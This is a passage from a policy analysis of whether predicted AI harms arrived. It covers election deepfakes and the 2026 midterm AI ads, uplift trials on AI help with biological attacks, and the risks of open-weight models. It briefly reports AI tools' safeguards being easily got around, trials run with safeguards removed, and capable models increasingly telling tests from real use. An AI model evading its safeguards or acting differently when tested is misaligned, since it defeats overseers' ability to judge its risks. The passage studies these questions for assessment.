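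De Nadal and Jančárik think such arguments are too reassuring. Studies that find a small audience for misinformation tend to cover few countries and can't measure what circulates on encrypted messaging services, which now carry a good deal of propaganda. A small group of believers can also have a large political influence. And some people may have little trouble distributing a fake. In Slovakia, prominent politicians shared the fake recording themselves.

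AI can also help with distribution. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI said it had stopped in the autumn of 2026. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some of the outlets published them, so AI helped the operatives reach the outlets' existing audiences.

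The other explanation is that the danger was real and precautions contained it. Clegg gives both explanations in the same passage, writing that the risks had not materialised in a significant way and that Meta's policies had been sufficient to reduce them. In February 2024, Meta and dozens of other companies had signed the AI Elections Accord, a pledge that lapsed at the end of that year. In the month before the US election, Meta blocked 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of Biden, Trump, Harris and their running mates.

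That number shows that people wanted such pictures, but not how many deceptive images Meta prevented. One person can make fifty requests, many of the requests were probably jokes, and anyone Meta refused could try another tool. We can't credit the refusals with protecting the election without knowing what those people did next.

The government's response to the Biden call is better evidence that the authorities would act, though it came late. In September 2024, eight months after the primary, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, fined Kramer $6 million in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) under a law against disguising who is calling. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal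 charge in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The penalties might have discouraged imitators in the last weeks of the 2024 campaign, but probably not earlier.

The most direct support for the idea that prevention worked comes from the interviews in India. Daepp and colleagues found that creators made their use of AI obvious partly because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. The researchers offer this as an alternative to Kapoor and Narayanan's account, since the creators could easily have afforded to make convincing fakes but were deterred by the likely consequences. People who sell political content have reason to describe themselves as careful, so their word isn't conclusive. But the creators identify a specific restraint and explain how it affected them, which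 a count of refused requests can't show.

Tests in 2026 suggest that AI tools' built-in safeguards were by then a weak barrier to election deepfakes. Between February and August, researchers at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, asked popular AI tools for deceptive election images, video and audio. Every tool produced something convincing, including a picture of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box. One tool, Runway, replaced the ballots in a similar scene with ordinary mail without notice, but Google's Gemini restored them when the researchers asked. The chatbots did much better with text. None of the six tested endorsed false claims about rigged elections, even when pressed. Ahmed, who worked on the study, also reports that by October ChatGPT was producing cartoons in response to such image requests, while Meta's tool produced a fake executive order that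 it had blocked in April.

These tests make it harder to argue that refusals by AI tools were what prevented a flood of fakes, because by 2026 the refusals were easy to get around and the flood did arrive, though from a different source. The tests don't show how well the safeguards worked in 2024.

### The 2026 midterms

The deepfakes that people feared in 2024 were mostly the work of hidden actors, such as foreign agents or anonymous pranksters. In 2026, American campaigns and their allies made them under their own names. One advertisement, which carried a notice that AI had helped to make it, showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, ran one showing an AI copy of his opponent, James Talarico, scrawling on a Bible in crayon. In Georgia,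 where the law didn't require an AI notice, Republicans ran a fake scene of Senator Jon Ossoff in a beauty salon without any notice, as Solender (2026) reported in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, tried to count the political ads that used AI. Its staff searched news reports, looked for ads with AI notices, and confirmed suspicious footage flagged by trained students. By May they had found 33 ads costing about $20 million. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) lists 164 ads costing just under $80 million by 4 September, and 220 ads costing $137 million by 11 October. After the vote on 3 November, the spending estimate was at least $187 million, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, a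 National Public Radio report.

NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) reported that the project had identified less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads for the whole 2024 election cycle. Taken at face value, spending grew by a factor of more than 3,700. The true growth may be smaller, because the project introduced its count of AI ads as new work in May 2026, and perhaps nobody searched the 2024 ads as thoroughly. The 2026 total also misses some ads, because well-made AI footage is hard to recognise, and includes others in which AI only touched up a picture. Even so, no plausible correction would make the increase small.

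It was still a small part of the campaign. Winslow reported in *Study*, a news item for the trade publication TV Tech, that political advertising was projected to total $11.6 billion in the 2026 cycle. The $187 million is about 1.6% of that.

Campaigns had good reasons to want these ads, including potential savings far larger than the 2024 study had found. Fred Davis, who makes campaign ads, told the New York Times that AI could now generate for about $200,000 a scene that had once cost $2 million to film, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan had found savings of a few hundred dollars because they examined crude fakes, not elaborate scenes. Their point about distribution also matters less here, since a campaign that can afford television time can already distribute its ads.

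Deepfakes were rare in politics in 2024 but no longer rare by 2026, so the warnings about their volume came true later than predicted. The midterms give much less support to the warnings that deepfakes would decide elections.

The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle told NPR that the AI ads hadn't been "necessarily pivotal", partly because so many were absurd. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, couldn't remember any that stood out. More than 90% of the spending supported Republican candidates, and many of them lost. But the strategists were giving their impressions, and neither compared voters who saw the ads with similar voters who did not.

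The election results don't show whether the ads worked, either. During the Republican primary in Texas, an AI ad supporting Paxton showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. In the general election his side used deepfakes against Talarico, and he lost. Judging the ads by who won would mean concluding that they worked in the primary and failed in the general election. Candidates who are behind may also be more willing to try something outrageous, in which case AI ads would be common in losing campaigns even if each one gained a few votes. To measure the effect, researchers would need something like an experiment that randomly divided similar areas and showed the ads in only some of them.

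Assessments of political ads made partly with AI might also need to look beyond people's choice of candidate. New York University's Center for Technology Policy suggested before the election that such ads probably do more to mobilise supporters or raise money than to change minds, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). If so, an ad could be worth its price to the sponsor without winning over any opponents.

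### Persuasion in a trial and in an election

Controlled experiments give more reason to worry about what AI can do. In some, most language models cheaply produced election falsehoods that seemed more human than text written by people. But a reader who thinks a person wrote a message may still not change her vote because of it.

To measure persuasion, researchers usually assign volunteers at random to see either a political message or something unrelated, then compare the two groups' opinions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the message caused it. Such experiments find modest effects for political persuasion in general. CREST's *Disinformation*, a review of the 2024 elections by a British centre for research on security threats, notes that small, short-term effects are possible on less prominent issues, and that Americans' direct exposure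 to covert influence operations is tiny.

A chatbot that persuades people in a trial may not change an election, mainly because few voters will talk to it. Suppose a ten-minute conversation persuades 4% of the people who don't already support a candidate, which would be an impressive result. In a trial, the researchers arrange for everyone to have the conversation. In an election with a million voters, the campaign might get 10,000 people to talk to its chatbot. If half of them already support the candidate, the chatbot persuades 200 of the other 5,000. If half of those 200 change back before polling day, the candidate gains 100 votes from the other side and the margin moves by 200. That would rarely change the result unless the race was already close enough for a recount.

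Volunteers in a persuasion trial often hear only one side, whereas in an election the opponent may have a chatbot too. Volunteers have also agreed to pay attention, which most voters have not. But the total effect depends heavily on how many people are reached. If half the electorate regularly discussed politics with an AI system that leaned one way, the same 4% would move the margin by 10,000 votes even after half the effect had faded. Persuasion trials are therefore useful indicators of capability, but a forecast of harm also needs an estimate of reach, and we can infer little from the 2024 elections about how many people will take political advice from chatbots in 2028.

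A fake can also affect people who know that it's fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that seeing a public figure do something bad in a synthetic video may leave viewers with negative feelings about that person anyway. A label identifying the video as AI-made would not necessarily remove those feelings.

### Doubt about what is real

Deepfakes can do damage without deceiving anyone. Once voters know that convincing fakes exist, a politician recorded taking a bribe can claim that the recording is AI-generated. Researchers call this advantage the *liar's dividend*. *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Walker, 2026) reports that Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, considers it more serious than deception itself. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are generally sceptical about AI misinformation, also count it among the real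 dangers.

The same doubt can harm innocent people. During Britain's 2024 election, a real candidate's profile picture looked edited with AI, and a rumour spread that he did not exist. He received online abuse over it. Stockwell partly blames exaggerated warnings about AI and elections, which he says had made people ready to believe such a story.

Voters can't easily check whether an image is fake. When the Brennan Center's researchers showed chatbots the fake election images, most of the chatbots failed to identify them as fake, including images they had generated. In a survey by the University of California, San Diego, about 61% of Americans, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats, said they were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. The survey doesn't show that these people had stopped believing genuine recordings. But when most people suspect fakery,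 it is easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and a database of deepfakes wouldn't include such denials because the recordings are real.

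## What trials found about AI help with biological weapons

Biological attacks were extremely rare before AI. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years. Only 36 involved a biological weapon, and at least half of those killed nobody. A few years without an AI-assisted attack were therefore likely whether or not the danger was growing.

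Researchers could test an assumption behind the warnings with uplift trials, which compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet.

### What Amodei told the Senate

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the clearest warning with a timeline when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. In a six-month study with biosecurity experts, Anthropic had found that the AI systems of the day could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" if progress continued for another two or three years and companies and governments did not put suitable safeguards in place. This would give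 many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

Amodei's forecast was about what AI would be able to do, with a deadline between July 2025 and July 2026. Researchers could confirm it by removing the safeguards from a model of that period and showing that people without specialist training could get from it all the knowledge they lacked for a biological attack. The forecast could come true without an attack, so the absence of one doesn't prove him wrong.

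The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes Amodei on the "substantial risk" and the "grave threat" to national security but omits his condition about safeguards. Including the condition is fairer to him, but it makes his claim harder to refute, because if companies add safeguards and nothing happens, he can say the safeguards worked. Trials that use models without safeguards avoid this problem.

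Amodei described Anthropic's findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for making weapons, but withholding the details meant outsiders had to trust a company's claims about the kind of product it makes. The first sizeable public trials appeared six months later.

### The trials of January 2024

Mouton and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked teams of three to play attackers and plan a biological attack. The 12 main teams were split evenly across four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two each had the internet and one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

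Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined each plan's biological and practical scores by multiplying them and taking the square root (the geometric mean). This penalises a plan with one fatal weakness. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for practicality would get 3, compared with 5 under an ordinary average.

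The teams with AI did slightly worse, averaging 3.30 compared with 3.52 for the teams without it. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time. The experts judged none of the plans satisfactory.

One of the two models refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users mostly went back to Google, so the result partly measures how well the model's safeguards worked. The makeup of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. An extra team of people skilled at getting around safeguards got the highest score, 5.24, mainly because its members read scientific papers carefully. However, only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other scores. Two other extra teams had AI but little experience of biology, and they finished last and third from last.

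Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and they recommended monitoring later models. But Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the researchers, who had tested only planning, may have overstated their results when they announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack.

OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. They answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. The biologists with GPT-4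 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version.

Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Answers also became somewhat more complete, though perhaps only because a chatbot writes more than a person taking notes. OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift" and said the differences were not statistically significant.

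### What a small trial can miss

A trial can find "no significant difference" even when AI helped. Whether that result is good evidence of no difference depends on the trial's *statistical power*, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose AI raises the share of students who complete an exercise from 20% to 26%. A trial with a hundred students in each group would produce a significant result only about one time in six. Detecting this effect four times out of five would require nearly 800 students in each group.

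RAND's trial had 12 main teams, and its published figures are compatible with AI making the plans anywhere from about a point worse to nearly a point better on the nine-point scale. Some effects within that range would be worrying. But if AI had turned poor plans into workable ones, the scores would have risen from about 3.5 to 7 or more, and even a trial this small would probably have shown it.

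OpenAI's trial had more people, but the company acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects. Correcting for the number of comparisons made detection even harder. If researchers make 50 comparisons and accept any result with a p-value below 5%, they should expect two or three false alarms even if there are no real effects. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 50 comparisons a result would need a p-value below 0.1%. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, which makes 50 possible comparisons. In a footnote, it reported that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

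The correction is standard practice, and researchers who drop it after seeing their results can find almost anything they want. But while it reduces false alarms, it also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI pointed out that this is a poor trade in a safety test, where missing a danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm. The trial gave some reason to suspect that GPT-4 helped experts find information, but much less reason to think it made a weapon easier to build.

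The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, commenting on OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, objected that if the model could not get an attacker over the threshold, we still would not know whether GPT-5 could. He also noted that a real group could take far more time than OpenAI's volunteers, work together and learn from mistakes.

### Better scores and better plans in 2025

The evidence on what AI models knew changed quickly. The nonprofit SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, especially what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Anthropic reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) that its Claude models went from scoring below expert virologists on it to comfortably above them within a year. The comparison is more impressive because the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

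The test is hard, though. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts got 21.1% on the questions that need no images, so a model could double that score and still get most of those questions wrong. The test also excludes explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows that a model knows a lot about practical virology, some of which might be useful for harm. It does not show whether a beginner could use the answers.

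Anthropic ran its own uplift trials, in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic reported that people using Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer mistakes that would ruin the plan. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, company co-founder Jared Kaplan said Opus 4 had performed significantly better than Google search and earlier models.

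The trials had only 8 to 10 people per group, with the consulting firm Deloitte as grader, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Trials this small can still reliably detect an effect if it is big enough. But Anthropic chose the task and ran the trials, and outsiders had little to compare them with. The institute listed no such trials at six other leading developers, including OpenAI, whose experiment with GPT-4 was by then about eighteen months old.

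Anthropic presented its result as an update to RAND's and said that models had become substantially better since 2023. Better models are probably the main reason the results differ, but RAND's teams had also struggled with refusals, whereas Anthropic had removed them. The two trials used different participants and graders, and Anthropic's participants had days instead of weeks. The experts in OpenAI's trial had a model without refusals in 2024 and still gained only a little, which makes it less likely that removing the safeguards accounts for all of the larger gain in Anthropic's trial.

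Anthropic acted on the result before it was sure what the result meant. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, which its own policy requires once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons capable of mass harm. The protections included filters that check questions and answers in real time and block certain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but it applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

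Anthropic didn't claim that AI had become able to help amateurs build biological weapons, though people sometimes cite this decision as proof that it had. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) raised the more basic question of whether the tests behind such decisions measure the danger at all. A person who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

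Anthropic had tested this in 2024 in a real laboratory with eight participants. The trial found no sign that Claude helped, but the participants without AI also did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people usually learn by watching and doing, might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed. However, the tasks were basic and the trial was too small to settle the question. Anthropic then helped sponsor a much larger one.

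### The laboratory trial of 153 beginners

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for four hours a day in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their five tasks together represented the work of producing a virus. They were given goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

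The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models' safety filters were switched off, so filters did not hold the AI group back. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance, so they couldn't choose a more flattering one afterwards.

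That measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results were compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

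The trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest public one of its kind, could easily have missed an effect that many people would consider alarming. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. Because so few people finished, the trial's actual power was much lower. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. For a tripling of the odds, to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

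The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 people like these participants would complete the central tasks without AI, about 87 would complete them with AI at the central estimate, with an interval from about 45 to 155.

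Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial had ended, so it deserves less trust than the one they had registered beforehand, although other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar pooled estimates. There were also signs that AI helped participants make progress even when they did not complete the tasks. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished this task about six days earlier.

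A separate group of specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the central tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were too high, and the group greatly overestimated how much AI would help. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament, by contrast, had underestimated how quickly AI models would improve on tests.

The trial was easier than a real attack because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine their work into one complete project. But the participants were beginners, had limited hours and could not get help from other people, so a skilled or well-organised group might have gained more from AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents AI companies, partly funded the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

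### Laboratory skill and the age of the models

One explanation for these results is that laboratory work depends on skills that a chatbot can't easily teach. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, understandably, since a video can show how to handle a delicate instrument and a written answer can only describe it. People who used the AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that it was helping them.

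In OpenAI's trial, the researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information people could already find with a quick search. Since attacks were still so rare, they reasoned that something else must be stopping people, such as a lack of access to a laboratory or of the expertise to use one. If so, a better source of information would not remove the main obstacle. British officials had made a similar point in 2023, when they predicted that dependence on physical supplies would continue to hold terrorists back.

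A lack of hands-on skill explains only some of what went wrong. More than half the participants without AI managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. One of the tasks that nearly everyone failed required a good deal of analysis, and the AI models often gave wrong answers on it. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A beginner can't easily spot such errors. The fault lay in the models' knowledge, which developers can improve, unlike a user's manual skill.

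Lack of knowledge has also stopped real attackers. Mouton and colleagues write that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in an attack with botulinum toxin because its members did not understand the bacterium that makes it. A group like that would have money and a place to work, so it might benefit more from an expert adviser than would an undergraduate with four hours a day.

The other explanation is that the trials are always out of date by the time they are published. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and published in January 2024. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and their participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The researchers warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the newest models could do, and noted that specialised biology tools released since the trial made fewer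 of the errors that had held people back.

This argument can excuse any disappointing result, since there will always be a newer model that nobody has tested in a laboratory. It is more convincing here because it leads to a testable prediction. If wrong answers were part of the obstacle, more people should complete the tasks that required analysis when the trial is repeated with more accurate models. If they still failed at about the same rate, the case that practical skill is the main barrier would be much stronger.

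Amodei's forecast reached its two-year mark midway through the laboratory trial, and no public evidence by then showed that it had come true. AI was helping people write better plans, but it had not filled in "all the missing pieces" even of the knowledge beginners needed, and beginners who used it were no more likely to complete the central work. He was right that the models would get much better at biology, but too pessimistic about how soon that would turn beginners into capable attackers, at least if the deadline was two years.

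For the third year, the evidence comes mainly from developers judging their own products. In its 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with AI than with the internet alone, although even the best plans were not fully workable. That is a reason for concern about people who already have years of training, but it doesn't show that AI had made beginners capable of an attack, which was the main point of Amodei's warning.

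Whether governments were right to relax depends partly on when the evidence appeared. When national leaders shifted their focus to growth in early 2025, the main public trials were the two from January 2024, which were small, tested old models and measured only written work. The best evidence that AI gave beginners little practical help appeared a year after the Paris summit, so it can't have caused that shift. In between, results from tests of knowledge and planning had become more worrying.

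Governments continued to address the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks. Britain's renamed AI Security Institute kept biological weapons on its list of risks. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan included investment in biosecurity, tests of AI models for national security threats, and stronger screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. That screening would make an attack harder whether the attacker got advice from AI or elsewhere.

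## Open-weight releases and the disasters they were expected to cause

Anthropic could put filters on Claude Opus 4 because it controlled every computer the model ran on. Developers of open-weight models give up that control when they publish the weights. Since 2019, people have predicted that one open release after another would cause harms ranging from spam to biological weapons.

### The releases and the fears

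In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. It published a small version but held back the largest, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released bigger versions in stages, and when it published the last one in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had called the delay an experiment and had not predicted a disaster by any date, though its fear looks excessive in hindsight because far more capable models are now free to download.

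Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model appeared online within days. In June, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They complained that LLaMA was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). The harms they listed were spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment (letter published by Senator Hawley's office, 2023).

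The harms the senators warned of were all common before LLaMA existed, and their letter included no figure or deadline. If LLaMA had increased fraud by 2%, probably nobody would have noticed, so the lack of a visible disaster doesn't show that the senators were wrong. VentureBeat reported that some experts saw the letter itself as the threat, because it might lead Congress to restrict open-source AI.

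By July 2024 Meta was publishing its best models on purpose. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on one set of machine-learning problems. Anyone willing to pay OpenAI had been able to use GPT-4 since March 2023, so the main new danger from Llama 3.1 was that users could remove its safeguards.

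The Chinese company DeepSeek closed the gap faster. In January 2025, it released R1, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, four months after OpenAI introduced its first such model. R1 alarmed investors and politicians, but the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but if honest businesses found little use for R1, criminals may not have found much either. But the analysts think the best open models of 2026 can do much of the programming work that companies pay Anthropic for.

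In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It reported that it had trained a version of the larger one for misuse in biology and hacking, and that even this version stayed below the company's own threshold for high risk. Two days later it released GPT-5, which was well ahead of the larger open model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into a single index of AI capability, gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and the open model about 141.

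Chinese companies made the leading open models of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed releasing the weights until it had finished its safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In the meantime, it let selected security partners use the model. This approach resembled OpenAI's with GPT-2.

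Z.ai had a more concrete reason for caution than OpenAI had in 2019. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws. It outscored leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI but trailed both companies' models on a harder test of exploiting real flaws.

### How to measure the risk that a release adds

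In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of an open release. Some of the researchers worked for Meta or Hugging Face, which hosts open models, so they had a stake in the subject. But their method is useful whatever one thinks of openness, and they applied it to the use of AI to find security holes in software, a threat that has become more important since.

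The analyst first describes the threat, including the attackers and their resources. Here the attackers might be lone hackers, small groups or governments. The analyst then asks how much risk exists without open models. There was already plenty, because hackers had long used programs that feed software random input until something breaks. The third step is to list existing defences. Companies protect their systems in several layers, pay outsiders to report bugs, and can run the same bug-finding programs as the attackers.

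To judge what risk open models add, Kapoor and colleagues compared them with closed models and with older tools. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model to find security holes automatically. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, but this might not catch a criminal, because a request to find bugs looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or from the software's owner.

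The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. The researchers thought defenders could respond well, because language models could improve their tools, and Google already used the models to help explain what malicious files did. The last step is to state the assumptions, which were that defenders would keep their advantage in access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. On that basis, the researchers judged the marginal risk to be low.

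*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) checked seven earlier studies of different threats against a framework for assessing how much risk open models add, and found six of them incomplete. It didn't conclude that the six were wrong, only that none had shown by itself that open models made society less safe. For example, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) described how people might misuse open models for cyber-attacks, but didn't establish how much worse this would be than what hackers could already do.

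Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. An analyst who always compares a new model with what is already freely available will also miss most of the risk that builds up over many releases. If each new open model made an attack 10% easier than it was with the previous one, each release would look almost harmless beside its predecessor, but after ten releases the attack would be about 2.6 times as easy.

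A comparison made on release day can also go out of date, because users keep modifying the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses R1 as an example. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around a model's safeguards, and further training can weaken those safeguards again. Testing before release is also becoming less reliable, because the most capable models increasingly tell tests from real use.

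### The harms that did follow

When Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to sexual images altered without the subject's consent, they reached a very different answer, judging the marginal risk considerable and a good defence hard to find. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 an automated service on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open image models let people with no editing skill make pictures of a particular person, and some run on a phone or laptop. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily remove the block.

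Offenders also used AI to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, reported in October 2023 that it had found thousands of these images on one dark-web forum in a month. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. Kapoor and colleagues feared the volume might overwhelm the police.

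In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, but a company can do little to enforce a licence on someone who already has the weights. Within days, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American defence agencies and contractors.

Axios also reported in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyber-attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that lets a model carry out multi-step tasks. It can be open-source even when the model inside it is closed, so this is weaker evidence about open-weight models than it may seem.

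Open models have caused harm, including intimate-image abuse, but as far as is publicly known, no disaster with mass casualties has depended on one. The victims of this abuse are mostly private individuals, and thousands of separate cases attract less attention from national leaders than one explosion would, so ministers can miss the problem even when the police are overwhelmed.

### From monitoring to promotion

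Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for a report on open models. The NTIA, the department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, delivered it in July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. California was then debating SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considers three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models and preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommends monitoring. According to NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should collect evidence, evaluate it and keep the option of restricting some models later. NTIA's fact sheet (2024) limits this advice to "currently available systems".

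The officials said it was hard to predict from current evidence what open models would be able to do or how they would affect society, and that the report offered "relatively little insight" into future models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). They thought the evidence was too thin to justify a restriction and proposed to improve it, but they did not claim that the absence of disasters had shown open models to be safe.

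It was reasonable to monitor open-weight models before deciding whether to restrict them, but this approach carried a risk. A government can recall most products when they prove harmful, but it can't recall an open model. If the first sign of danger comes from a model that is already public, it is too late to restrict that model. Monitoring therefore works only if officials detect the danger before such a model is released, most likely by testing more advanced closed models.

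The Trump administration went further a year later. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 devoted a section to encouraging open models, and FedScoop quotes its aim of "leading open models founded on American values". The administration reasoned that businesses and universities worldwide might standardise on open models, and that the United States would be better off if those models were American. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as somewhat unexpected, since some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

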